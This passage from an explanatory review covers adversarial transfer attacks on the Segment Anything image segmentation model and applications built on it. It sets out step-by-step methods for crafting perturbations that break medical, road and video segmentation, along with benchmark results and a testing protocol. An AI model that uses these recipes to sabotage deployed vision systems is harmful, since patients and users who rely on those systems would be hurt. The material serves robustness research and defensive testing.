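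On COD10K, the learned start explains most of the small gain, and PGN with the learned start alone did slightly better than PGN with both remedies. This fits the researchers' explanation that knowledge extracted from public SAM is most reliable where the private model has inherited the most from it. The new loss has little to correct where the public gradient is already accurate.

### How far the new task lies from SAM's own

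Xia and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks transfer well when the private model's data and task resemble SAM's, and poorly otherwise. Their measurements of the encoders' features support this. On the medical and shadow models, MI-FGSM moved the public encoder's features a long way and the private encoder's much less. On the camouflage model, it moved both by about the same amount. With UMI-GRAT, the difference between the two encoders was small on all three models.

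How well SAM handles a task before adaptation may predict an attack's transfer better than how closely the images resemble SAM's training pictures. CT scans look nothing like those pictures, but the shadow images are ordinary photographs, and a plain attack still transferred poorly to the shadow model. Unadapted SAM already scored 0.783 on COD10K, and the adapters added 0.1. On shadows it scored 40.51, close to guessing, so the adapters had to change what the encoder computes much more.

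The shadow and camouflage models are the best pair to compare, because they share an encoder size and adaptation method. But Chen and colleagues trained for 90 passes over the shadow data and 20 over the camouflage data. Given the dataset sizes, the shadow model processed about one and a half times as many training examples in total, which could also have moved it further from public SAM. The medical model differs from both in encoder size, adaptation method and type of image, so its results cannot show which of these mattered.

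The shadow model's robustness may also have little to do with transfer. Shadows differ from their surroundings mainly in brightness over large areas, and a change of 10 steps per pixel can hardly hide that difference. A direct attack on the private shadow model would show how much damage is possible within the budget, but the paper gives no scores for one. A BER of 12.46 could therefore mean either that the attack lost much of its effect in transfer or that the model is hard to attack even directly.

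The medical result is the most worrying for a developer. The specialised domain gave some protection against standard attacks, which left the Dice score between 25 and 43. A modest change to the loss, which required no knowledge of medicine, CT scans or LoRA, removed nearly all of that protection.

### Matching the size of the encoder

Xia and colleagues do not state which version of SAM the attacker used against the medical model. They learned the starting pattern on ViT-H, but their timing test used ViT-B with images of 512 × 512 pixels, the medical model's input size, so ViT-B was probably the surrogate. If so, the attacker had the right encoder size without having to discover it.

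A separate test on 500 SA-1B images gives an idea of how much this matters. The researchers computed perturbations on each of SAM's three sizes and measured how well all three could still segment the images.

| Perturbation computed on | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2.21 | 9.27 | 15.41 |
| ViT-L | 23.05 | 2.40 | 28.67 |
| ViT-H | 25.26 | 18.12 | 2.25 |

*Mean intersection over union in % under UMI-GRAT, for the version of SAM named at the top of each column*

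The attack always did less damage when the surrogate encoder and the target's encoder were different sizes. The smallest surrogate worked best, whereas the giant version had transferred best among the DINOv2 models, so the advice to use the largest encoder does not apply to SAM. UMI-GRAT did not always improve on plain MI-FGSM. When computed on ViT-L, its perturbations transferred slightly worse than MI-FGSM's, which left scores of 21.11% on ViT-B and 25.10% on ViT-H. The paper gives no scores for unaltered images in this test, so its table can be used to compare surrogates but not to measure how much each attack reduced accuracy.

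An attacker unsure of the size could compute one perturbation against all three public versions together. Xia and colleagues did not try this.

### Victims and conditions outside the tests

All three victims keep SAM's original encoder weights and add small modules to them, although the paper describes the models as fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning could produce a larger and less regular deviation, and on other encoders it protected some models almost completely and others hardly at all. The noise-weighted loss might help in such cases because it is designed to tolerate unknown changes, but its success against a rank-4 LoRA update is little evidence that it would work against much larger ones.

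None of the attacked models had a defence. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they neither propose nor test one, and that they attacked only SAM and models built on it. Developers have also moved to newer encoders. *SAM2-Adapter* (2024), a successor to the shadow and camouflage models, uses SAM 2 and raised the clean Sα on COD10K to 0.899. Researchers have since tried UMI-GRAT on SAM 3, and Qin, Wang and colleagues reran this benchmark with a newer attack, VeSCA, in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025).

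In the experiments, the attacker also has full control over the digital image. In a hospital, this would mean altering the file between the scanner and the model. SAMed enlarges its CT slices from 224 × 224 to 512 × 512 pixels before encoding them, and the timing test suggests that the attack altered the enlarged version. An attacker who could change only the smaller original would have about a fifth as many pixels to alter, and the enlargement would smooth the adversarial pattern. A printed pattern or an altered object would also have to remain effective under changes in lighting, angle and focus when photographed. The study includes no photographs of printed patterns or altered objects.

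## A robustness test for everything built on SAM

Qin and colleagues present VeSCA (Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack) as a way to find the weaknesses that applications inherit from SAM before an attacker does. Like UMI-GRAT, it needs only SAM's public image encoder and the image to be altered, and it has the same budget of 10. VeSCA searches for a region of altered images that all disturb the encoder, rather than for a single image as most attacks do, and then picks one from the region at random. The researchers hope that a model adapted from SAM shares much of this region, so that nearly any image in it will also break the adapted model.

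### Regions that two models share

The idea of a shared region goes back to Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, who counted how many independent directions lead from an ordinary image to a misclassified one. Any direction that points partly the same way as the gradient raises the loss, though less steeply. Suppose a perturbation fools the model once it achieves a fraction α of the increase that a step along the gradient would achieve. To a first approximation, the largest possible number of mutually perpendicular directions that do so is

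k = 1/α², rounded down

or the number of pixels, if that is smaller. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the squared components of the gradient along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its own squared length. If a fifth of the steepest increase is enough, there are 25 such directions.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions they found fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Between two convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

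The team also measured the distance between the networks' decision boundaries. In an adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was an average of 1.64 from the starting digit, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first's. Adversarial training of the second network widened this gap to 0.63. A perturbation of about 2.3 would therefore still fool both networks on average, and the attack allowed perturbations of up to 5.

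Tramèr and colleagues also built an example in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and perturbations transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. They then changed two central pixels in every image to have the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. The quadratic model can detect this difference by multiplying the two pixels, but the linear model cannot. Both models were still easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other.

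These models were all tiny, and each pair learned the same task. An application adapted from SAM starts with SAM's weights, and that shared start is a better reason to expect a shared region. But VeSCA computes its region on SAM alone, and Qin and colleagues infer the overlap from the attack's success without measuring it.

### Building the region on SAM's encoder

VeSCA describes the region with simplices. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of its corner points, or vertices. Two vertices give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices, and in VeSCA every vertex is an altered version of the same image. The procedure is:

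1. Run 40 images from SA-1B, SAM's training data, through the encoder and average their features. Call the average μ.
2. Compute a first altered image x′ with ten steps of MI-FGSM, maximising ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − ‖f(x′) − μ‖. The features move away from those of the original image x and towards what is typical of SAM's training data.
3. Divide the result into 64 × 64 patches, rotate each patch by a random angle and rearrange them all. Three such shuffled versions and the unshuffled one give the first vertices of four simplices.
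4. Add vertices to each simplex one at a time. A new vertex starts at the average of the existing ones and takes ten gradient steps, which increase the average feature distance of points drawn at random from the simplex.
5. From the third vertex onwards, also reward the simplex for having a large volume.
6. When every simplex has four vertices, draw random weights and output the weighted average of the vertices as the final image.

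Steps 4 and 5 together maximise

average of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ over points x′ in the simplex + λ · log V

where V is the volume and λ sets its importance. Without the second term, the vertices could gather around one strong perturbation, and the region would be little more than a point. Doubling all the distances between four vertices multiplies the volume by eight, which adds about 2.1 to log V.

The shuffling in step 3 is meant to disrupt attention between patches. SAM normally receives images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so each patch in the 64 × 64 grid is 16 pixels wide, the same size as the patches its encoder turns into tokens.

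### Why an average stays within the budget

Random sampling is only useful if every image it can produce is permitted. This is guaranteed as long as the vertices are permitted, because the weights ωₘ are never negative and add up to 1. For any pixel,

|Σ ωₘxₘ − x| = |Σ ωₘ(xₘ − x)| ≤ Σ ωₘ|xₘ − x| ≤ ε

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 10, and the four vertices give it the values 110, 96, 103 and 90. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the final value is 44 + 28.8 + 20.6 + 9 = 102.4. The pixel changes by only 2.4, far less than the budget allows, because the increases and decreases partly cancel. Averaging therefore weakens the perturbation wherever some vertices raise a pixel's value and others lower it.

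Qin and colleagues' formulas require every simplex to stay within the budget, but the pseudo-code in their supplement has no step that enforces this. Each new vertex starts from the average of the earlier ones and can then move by another full budget. Without clipping, the second vertex could be 20 steps from the original, the third 25 and the fourth about 28. The shuffling is a larger problem because, as printed, it rearranges the whole altered image, and a photograph cut into 4,096 shuffled pieces is very far from the original. The real program presumably shuffles only the perturbation or clips the result, since otherwise the damage would be trivial to cause. The code would settle the question, but in the introduction to its public page, *SAM_VeSCA*, the GitHub user Seveone was still only promising in February 2026 to tidy it up soon.

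### Roads, shadows and text prompts

VeSCA's target models include the shadow and camouflage models that Xia and colleagues had attacked, and two new ones. The first, SAM-Road, traces road networks in satellite images. The test used CityScale, a dataset covering 20 US cities, and measured SAM-Road's recall, the share of the true road network that it finds. The second, Grounded SAM, segments whatever a text phrase describes, using a separate detector to locate the objects and pass their positions to SAM.

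Qin and colleagues write that their victim models cover original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned SAM encoders. Grounded SAM uses the original encoder and the shadow and camouflage models use adapters, so SAM-Road must be the fully fine-tuned one. Xia and colleagues had not tested a fully fine-tuned model.

The rival attacks include Attack-SAM, which computes its perturbation on the whole of SAM, including the mask decoder, and MANDA, which also searches for a region of perturbations but describes it with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

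| Attack | Shadow, BER | CAMO, Sα | CHAMELEON, Sα | Roads, recall | Grounded SAM, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.011 | 0.847 | 0.896 | 67.9% | 51.3% |
| Attack-SAM | 1.433 | 0.658 | 0.615 | 47.1% | 46.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 3.008 | 0.372 | 0.342 | 34.1% | 42.1% |
| ILPD | 4.597 | 0.346 | 0.338 | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| BSR | 4.987 | 0.420 | 0.363 | 28.6% | 36.1% |
| MANDA | 4.257 | 0.331 | 0.335 | 29.5% | 32.3% |
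| UMI-GRAT | 11.960 | 0.335 | 0.322 | 23.0% | 32.8% |
| VeSCA | 13.228 | 0.316 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 28.9% |

*Damage at a budget of 10. A higher BER, or a lower value in the other columns, means more damage.*

VeSCA did the most damage in every column. Full fine-tuning did not protect the road model: even plain MI-FGSM halved its recall, and under VeSCA it missed four fifths of the roads. Grounded SAM lost a smaller share of its score than the road model, although its SAM encoder is unmodified. This may be because the perturbation does not target Grounded SAM's separate detector. Attack-SAM's poor results fit the evidence from classifiers that perturbations aimed at a public model's output transfer badly to systems with a different head.

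VeSCA's lead over the other attacks is much smaller than the damage it does. The 12.7% improvement in the paper's abstract is its largest relative lead over the next best attack. It comes from the road model, where recall was 20.0% under VeSCA and 23.0% under the next best attack. On the camouflage images, the relative gains were between 1.2% and 4.5%. Xia and colleagues reported an Sα of 0.310 for plain ILPD on CAMO, which is lower, and so a stronger attack, than VeSCA's 0.316, but Qin and colleagues got only 0.346 when they reran ILPD. The two ILPD results therefore differ by more than the gaps between attacks that determine the camouflage ranking.

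The shadow result may also slightly overstate how well VeSCA works. Qin and colleagues chose its settings, such as the number of simplices and the weight of the volume term, by measuring the shadow model's error under attack. A real attacker cannot see that error. The road and Grounded SAM results are better evidence in this respect because the paper describes no such tuning on those models.

### Most of the gain comes from the starting point

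To see which parts of VeSCA matter, Qin and colleagues changed how the first vertices were made and attacked the shadow model again.

| How the simplices start | Shadow, BER |
|---|---|
| Older image transformations (DTSI) | 5.231 |
| Shuffled and rotated blocks, as in BSR | 6.012 |
| VeSCA's patch shuffling | 6.258 |
| UMI-GRAT's learned pattern | 10.763 |
| Pull towards SAM's average features | 11.517 |
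| Pull towards SAM's average features, and patch shuffling | 13.228 |

Adding the pull to the version with patch shuffling more than doubled the error, from 6.258 to 13.228. Adding the shuffling to the version with the pull raised it by only 1.7. The pull also requires few images. In tests with 20 to 200 SA-1B images, the results levelled off above 40 images, whereas UMI-GRAT learned its starting pattern from 20,000. VeSCA takes ten steps to make its adjustment, while UMI-GRAT made a similar one in a single step.

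Every row in the table uses simplices, so the experiment cannot show how much they contribute. Measuring that would require a plain MI-FGSM attack with only the pull added. Indirect evidence suggests that simplices contribute modestly. BSR scored 4.987 alone in the main test and 6.012 when combined with simplices. Simplices that started from UMI-GRAT's pattern scored 10.763, less than UMI-GRAT's 11.960, although UMI-GRAT also uses its noise-weighted loss. The shared-region theory inspired VeSCA, but the part of the attack that contributes most could be used without the theory.

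It is also unclear why the pull works. Qin and colleagues argue that SAM's gradients are more trustworthy for images that resemble its training data. But any fixed target may help, by giving the attack a consistent direction in which to erase what is particular to the image. Pulling the features towards the average of an unrelated collection of images would help distinguish the two explanations.

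The simplices seem to make the attack more consistent. Qin and colleagues compared the image at the centre of each region with five random ones from the same region. With VeSCA, the damage usually differed by less than 10%, and by about 11% at most. It varied more within MANDA's regions.

This consistency takes a lot of computation. With six random points per step, the best setting in the supplement, the 12 added vertices require 720 passes through the encoder, compared with ten for a whole MI-FGSM attack. The simplices are independent, so four GPUs can share the work, and Qin and colleagues point out that speed matters little in a test run offline. But they did not give the rival attacks the same amount of computation.

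### Stronger combinations and the weakest module

Xia and colleagues reported higher errors than VeSCA's 13.228 for a shadow model adapted from SAM. UMI-GRAT reached 33.98 when combined with PGN and 15.56 when combined with ILPD. Qin and colleagues compared VeSCA only with UMI-GRAT on its own.

The figures come from different set-ups. Both studies used the ISTD shadow images and a budget of 10, but the unattacked model had an error of 1.43 in one and 1.011 in the other, so the model weights or the scoring probably differed. UMI-GRAT alone produced similar errors in both, 12.46 and 11.960. Repeated runs of UMI-GRAT with PGN did not reproduce the error of 33.98, but their average of 16.41 is still higher than VeSCA's result. PGN might strengthen VeSCA too, but until someone tests that combination, developers should not treat VeSCA as the hardest available test.

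In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks on Weak Block of SAM Downstream Models*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2025) present a different attack, FSGR (fragile section gradient robustness). It uses feature similarity to find the weakest module in SAM's encoder, one that different tasks share and that is the easiest to activate, and then concentrates on that module. FSGR also adds a gradient-robust loss with the same purpose as UMI-GRAT's. Ding and colleagues report that FSGR outperforms the baselines on medical, shadow and camouflage models.

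Like the Downstream Transfer Attack on classifiers, FSGR selects the most vulnerable layers before attacking them. Knowing which module is weakest could be more useful to a developer than another error score, because it suggests which part of the encoder to harden or retrain.

### Reading a pass or a failure

A failed test is fairly easy to interpret. If VeSCA cuts a road model's recall from 67.9% to 20.0%, damaging images exist within the budget, and someone without the model's weights can compute them. This is true even if the theory of shared regions is wrong.

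A pass means only that one attack, computed on one surrogate, failed. Attack-SAM raised the shadow model's error only from 1.011 to 1.433, and a developer who stopped there might have called the model robust. VeSCA raised the same model's error to 13.228 with the same nominal budget.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *SegTrans* that segmentation models in general are also highly vulnerable to direct attacks, but that perturbations often transfer poorly between them. Their method raised the success rate of transfer attacks by an average of 8.55% over the best earlier method, so part of the apparent safety came from weak attacks. The digits with the planted clue are an extreme case, since both models were easy to fool directly but neither was vulnerable to perturbations made against the other.

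Developers can attack their own finished model directly, using its real gradients, which VeSCA's attacker cannot do. A direct attack normally does more damage than a transferred one, so it gives a better idea of the worst case. The difference between the two results shows roughly how much protection the private weights provide, and that protection is lost if the weights leak. Qin and colleagues report no direct attacks on their victim models.

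Meta, which publishes the encoder, cannot inspect private applications built on it. But before releasing a new encoder, Meta could adapt it to several tasks and run transfer attacks on the adapted models. VeSCA may be more useful to Meta for this than to the developer of a single application.

### Conditions for a sound test

Researchers have no agreed way to run such tests. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews hundreds of works on transfer attacks and concludes that the lack of a standard framework may have biased assessments of them. Such bias can make an attack appear to transfer better or worse than it does.

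Testers can underestimate the danger by choosing the wrong surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares an attacker who must use an undefended surrogate with one who may also choose a defended one. Having the choice increased the expected loss of accuracy by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 4.22 on ImageNet, to 3.73 and 2.15 times its original size, respectively. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds, across 32 pairs of surrogate and target, that transfer depends on how the surrogate was trained. Its most striking result concerns attacks from one adversarially trained model on another. A developer who has hardened a model should therefore test it with attacks built on hardened copies of the public encoder as well as on the original.

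Attack settings also matter. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that randomly resizing the input, a standard step in transfer attacks, helps in some cases and hurts in others. Random transformations may have had similarly mixed effects with SAM. When Xia and colleagues added DMI-FGSM's random transformations to UMI-GRAT, the shadow model's error fell from 12.46 to 5.48, while the Dice score on CT scans hardly changed (5.22 and 5.28).

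A lenient test can also exaggerate transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that, under a permissive protocol, a high success rate can result from the choice of surrogate. Its evaluations normally use only images that every surrogate and target system handled correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as successes. Masks are rarely completely right or wrong, so a segmentation test should instead report how much the attack lowers each image's score.

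Taken together, these findings suggest a protocol for an application built on SAM:

1. Measure the unaltered images with the same weights and scoring, and include random noise of the same size as a control.
2. Compute perturbations on every public size of the encoder, and on hardened copies if the application has a defence.
3. Adapt the encoder to the same task in several ways, from a frozen encoder to full fine-tuning, so that the effect of the adaptation is not confused with that of the task.
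4. Run several attacks and combinations with different random seeds. Report the average as well as the worst result for each image.
5. Give the attacker full knowledge of any defence, and attack the finished model directly.

VeSCA's experiments meet part of this standard. They include clean baselines and three degrees of adaptation, but each degree comes with a different task, so the task rather than the fine-tuning may explain the road model's collapse. The surrogate is always public SAM, and none of the victims has a defence. VeSCA also outputs a random image from its region, which suits an attacker with one attempt. A tester can draw hundreds of images from the same region with little extra computation and keep the most damaging one.

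### Official expectations

Government bodies ask for this kind of security in general terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks and defences for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is meant to provide a common language for other standards and for future guides on assessing the security of AI systems. Its main audience is people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. That includes both the publisher of an encoder and the developers who build on it, but the taxonomy does not require either of them to run a test or set a passing score for one.

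Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The duty falls on the provider of the finished system, so a company that sells a high-risk product built on SAM cannot meet it simply by pointing to a weakness in Meta's encoder.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement or critical infrastructure, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For high-risk systems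 embedded in regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. The later date would probably apply to a model that outlines organs in CT scans if it is part of a medical device. Many other applications of SAM, such as ordinary photo editing, are unlikely to count as high-risk.

Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not prescribe a particular attack, budget or pass mark. There is no established method for measuring robustness to attacks through a shared encoder.

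## Whether the weakness persists in SAM 2 and SAM 3

UMI-GRAT and VeSCA both start from the first SAM, which Meta published in 2023. Meta has since released SAM 2, which follows objects through video, and SAM 3, which finds everything in an image that matches a text phrase. Faint perturbations can badly degrade the output of both newer models, although attacks built around the first SAM's output are much less effective against them. Experiments so far have tested only the public models, not applications fine-tuned from them.

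### From erasing a mask to attacking the encoder

SAM outputs a number for every pixel, and a pixel belongs to the mask if its number is above zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, tried to erase masks by pushing these numbers down to −10, a typical value for background. For a pixel with output y, their loss is

( max(y, −10) + 10 )²

and the attacker minimises its average. An object pixel at 5 contributes 225, and a background pixel at −25 contributes nothing. Without the maximum, the background pixel would also contribute 225, so gradient descent would spend part of the budget on raising it. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the overlap between SAM's masks for the original and the altered image fell from 1 to 0.0487, or to 0.1639 without the maximum. Zhang and colleagues could also make SAM return a mask of their choice, such as the outline of a cow for a picture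 of a dog.

The attack's success depended heavily on the prompt. A perturbation computed for one click left an overlap of 0.4234 when the user clicked elsewhere. Computing it for 400 clicks at once lowered the overlap to 0.0971.

In *SAM Meets UAP*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for a universal perturbation against SAM. The usual way of optimising on images failed, so they used contrastive learning centred on the perturbation itself. For each training image, *DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as AdvEncoder, merges the masks from ten random prompts into one outline of the main content. It then pushes SAM's output towards −1 inside the outline and +1 outside it, so that object and background change places. A further term distorts the fine texture, as in AdvEncoder.

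A pattern computed from 100 images, with pixel changes limited to 10/255, nearly disabled SAM. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, the mean intersection over union fell from 65.39% to 0.43% with click prompts and from 74.59% to 4.87% with box prompts. Attack-SAM's loss, adapted to produce a universal pattern, lowered the click score by only 2.91 points. Attacking SAM's output can therefore be very effective if the loss is well designed.

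Lu, Yang and Wang, in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, published in 2024, had a protective purpose. They wanted artists and private individuals to be able to publish images that other people could not easily cut up and reuse. A person who publishes an image cannot know which model or prompt someone will use on it, so their attack, UAD, works on the encoder's features:

1. Bend and shift parts of the original image x until its structure looks very different, but keep local patterns natural and the features within reach of a small perturbation. Call the result x̂.
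2. Compute a perturbation δ that moves the features towards those of x̂ and away from those of x:

minimise D( f(x + δ), f(x̂) ) − D( f(x + δ), f(x) )

where D is one minus the cosine similarity. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on SAM's smallest version at 8/255 and tested them on 1,000 images with 98,875 annotated masks.

| Attack | ViT-B (surrogate) | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many clicks | 68.07 | 77.14 | 78.71 |
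| Features away from the original (TAP) | 63.49 | 75.12 | 77.36 |
| Features towards another image (AA) | 61.06 | 70.70 | 72.87 |
| UAD | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 |

*Mean intersection over union in %*

The feature attacks did more damage than Attack-SAM, and those with a target image did the most. Lu and colleagues suggest that a shift away from the original image may be only noise in another model, while a shift towards a natural-looking image is meaningful in both. This would also help explain why VeSCA gained most from pulling features towards SAM's average. However, UMI-GRAT, which uses no target image, transferred much better between SAM's sizes, though with a slightly larger budget and a different scoring procedure.

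UAD gives an artist little protection. On ViT-H, the largest public version of SAM, only 23.42% of the masks fell below 50% overlap, so a person using it could still cut out most objects.

### Video memory in SAM 2

The user typically marks an object in the first frame of a video. SAM 2 stores that prompt and keeps a memory bank of features from earlier frames. For each new frame, it combines the current features with the stored ones before drawing the mask. If a perturbation hides the object in one frame, the memory may still contain enough information to find it.

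*Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DarkSAM reduced SAM's score by 98.25% on two video datasets, but SAM 2's by only 22.26%. Altering one frame in the middle of a video had little effect on SAM 2, but disturbing the features of the preceding frames, and therefore the model's memory, visibly damaged the current mask. The researchers also suspect that more varied training data made SAM 2 more robust in general.

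Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, adds one fixed pattern to every frame. Its loss has three aims:

- SAM 2 should take the object for background. To avoid dependence on one prompt, the attack divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each.
- The encoder's features should move away from those of the original frame and towards those of other videos.
- The features of consecutive altered frames should become less alike, so that the memory no longer fits the current frame.

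In the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues computed each attack directly on the smallest SAM 2 model. They tested the patterns with new prompts on 15 frames from each of 100 videos per dataset.

| Attack | YouTube-VOS | DAVIS | MOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 64.35 | 62.31 | 63.05 |
| DarkSAM | 67.51 | 57.00 | 51.96 |
| UAD | 49.39 | 53.66 | 53.51 |
| UAPGD | 42.59 | 53.60 | 50.80 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.03 | 42.47 | 33.67 |

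*Mean intersection over union in % on video, with clicks as prompts and a budget of 10/255. Without an attack, SAM 2 averaged over 76% across the study's video and image datasets.*

UAP-SAM2 roughly halved SAM 2's normal score. This is a serious loss, but DarkSAM succeeded almost completely against the first SAM. The results do not clearly favour attacks on features, because UAPGD, a general method first designed for classifiers, did slightly more damage on average than UAD, which attacks only features.

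How much the memory term contributes is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues write that their attack is consistently stronger on video than on single images, and take this as evidence that it disrupts the link between frames. The universal pattern is stronger on video in five of the six averages they report, but the version that computes a separate perturbation for each image is stronger in only one of six. However, removing any of the three terms weakened the attack.

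The pattern also worked on Sam2long, which extends SAM 2 to long videos without further training. Because the encoder is unchanged, this result is little evidence of whether the pattern works on fine-tuned applications.

### The presence score in SAM 3

SAM 3 takes a phrase such as "yellow bus" and returns a mask for every match. It first produces a set of candidates, each with a mask and a probability of matching the phrase. It also estimates the probability that the image contains anything matching the phrase at all. With ℓᵢ for the raw output of candidate i, p for the raw presence output, and σ for the function that turns such outputs into probabilities, the final score is

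sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

Suppose SAM 3 keeps candidates that score above 0.5. It keeps a candidate with a probability of 0.9 and a presence probability of 0.95, which scores 0.855. If a perturbation lowers the presence probability to 0.5, the same candidate scores 0.45 and SAM 3 discards it, however good its mask is. SAM 3 also discards every other candidate, because their probabilities cannot exceed 1 and their scores therefore cannot exceed 0.5.

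Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, identified this shared factor as a new point of attack. Their method, UCD, learns one pattern from 100 images, half from each of two datasets. Every image comes with up to four phrases for things it contains. The attacker minimises

0.5 · score + 0.15 · area + 0.5 · overlap − feature distance

with these terms:

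- **Score** is the average amount by which the ten highest final scores exceed a set margin.
- **Area** is the average share of the image that the three top-scoring masks cover.
- **Overlap** compares each of these masks with the top three masks for the unaltered image, takes the highest Dice score, and averages the results.
- **Feature distance** is ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² / ‖f(x)‖², measured at the last feature map of the image encoder.

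The area and overlap terms are meant to degrade any good masks that remain above the threshold after the scores are lowered. The feature term does not depend on the phrase, so it should help the pattern work on concepts not in the training set.

Wang and colleagues tested the pattern on five datasets at a budget of 8/255. Their main measure, average precision (AP), rises when a model finds objects with accurate masks and falls when it makes false detections. Their second measure, cgF1, is SAM 3's own and also covers phrases that match nothing in the image, so they could compute it for only two datasets.

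| Attack | Mask AP, five datasets | cgF1, two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| DarkSAM | 59.52 | 50.24 |
| UAPGD | 57.75 | 46.00 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 46.20 |
| CPA | 47.54 | 28.44 |
| GRAT | 21.76 | 22.24 |
| UCD | 18.73 | 20.49 |

*Average scores in %. CPA is a cross-prompt attack first made for SAM, and GRAT is UMI-GRAT's noise-weighted feature loss.*

### Shared features against one model's output

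Wang and colleagues optimised every attack from scratch on SAM 3, with the same images and number of updates. Even with full access to SAM 3, optimising DarkSAM's loss produced a pattern that did no harm on average, so the result does not come from reusing an old pattern. GRAT caused 93% of the drop in AP that UCD caused, even though it does not use phrases, presence scores or masks.

The difference makes sense because DarkSAM's loss was designed for a model that returns one map per prompt, in which the sign of each number decides the mask. SAM 3 returns many candidates, and their scores determine which ones count. A feature loss doesn't depend on the output format, so an attacker can apply it to each new model with few changes.

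UCD's internal tests mostly support this reading. Removing the feature term weakened the attack more than removing any other term. Training with phrases shuffled between images, so that many no longer matched their image, still lowered AP to 27.71. With only one phrase per image, the full attack left AP at 46.00, far above GRAT's result. A poorly estimated output loss may thus steer the search away from more damaging changes.

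The presence score looks less important than the paper suggests. A version of UCD that targeted only the presence score left AP at 57.34, while one that targeted only the candidates' probabilities left it at 37.45. If both versions kept the feature term, it is hard to see why the first had so little effect, since GRAT had a large effect using features alone. If both versions dropped the feature term, comparing them with the full attack exaggerates the value of combining the two targets.

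A feature term does not guarantee a successful attack. UAP-SAM2 has one but barely affected SAM 3. The test may have understated the attack's strength, because Zhou and colleagues designed it for ten passes over the training data and Wang and colleagues used only one. The test also used unrelated single images, on which the attack's memory term can have little effect.

These experiments show that one method of attack still works after two redesigns of SAM, but not that a perturbation computed on the first SAM would break SAM 3. In the DINOv2 experiments, perturbations transferred poorly between most pairs of separately trained encoders, so an attacker would probably need the encoder from the same generation of SAM as the target.

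### SAM 3.1, video and small samples

Wang and colleagues applied the pattern unchanged to SAM 3.1, an update with the same text interface and presence score. AP fell from 45.75 to 13.66, a relative loss of 70%, compared with 68% on SAM 3. Attacks normally weaken when transferred to another model, so the two encoders are probably very similar. The result is good evidence that an ordinary update may leave the weakness in place, but weaker evidence that the attack would transfer to an independently trained model.

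The effect on video was smaller. The researchers altered the first few frames of 15-frame clips and scored only the unaltered frames that followed. Altering one frame lowered AP on the next 14 from 47.45 to 43.45. Altering 14 frames lowered AP on the last frame from 53.94 to 43.58. SAM 3's memory therefore carries some damage forward, but the model recovers most of its accuracy on clean frames. These scores do not cover an attacker who controls the whole video and so would alter every frame.

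The samples were small, at 100 images per dataset (averaged over three random draws) and 50 videos, compared with 2,000 images per dataset in DarkSAM's tests. A fall of 40 points is too large to blame on sampling. But UCD's lead over GRAT is only 3 points on average and 0.57 on one dataset, and the paper gives no measure of spread, so it is uncertain which attack is stronger.

UCD's effect also depends strongly on the budget. AP stayed at 56.73 with a budget of 4/255 but fell to 5.81 at 16/255. SAM 3 may resist the fainter pattern, but the optimiser's settings could also explain part of the result. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the learning rate of 0.03 is almost as large as the 8/255 budget and about twice the 4/255 budget. Smaller steps might produce a more damaging faint pattern.

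### Defences that change the model

In *ASAM*, Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) fine-tuned SAM on adversarial images, mainly to improve its segmentation. They used "natural" adversarial examples, which resemble ordinary variation in photographs more than faint pixel noise. The tuning required eight graphics processors and 1% of SAM's training data, according to the project page, vivo's *ASAM* (2024). Li and colleagues report better results on many segmentation tasks, but those results do not show that the tuned model resists DarkSAM or UMI-GRAT, which use a different kind of perturbation.

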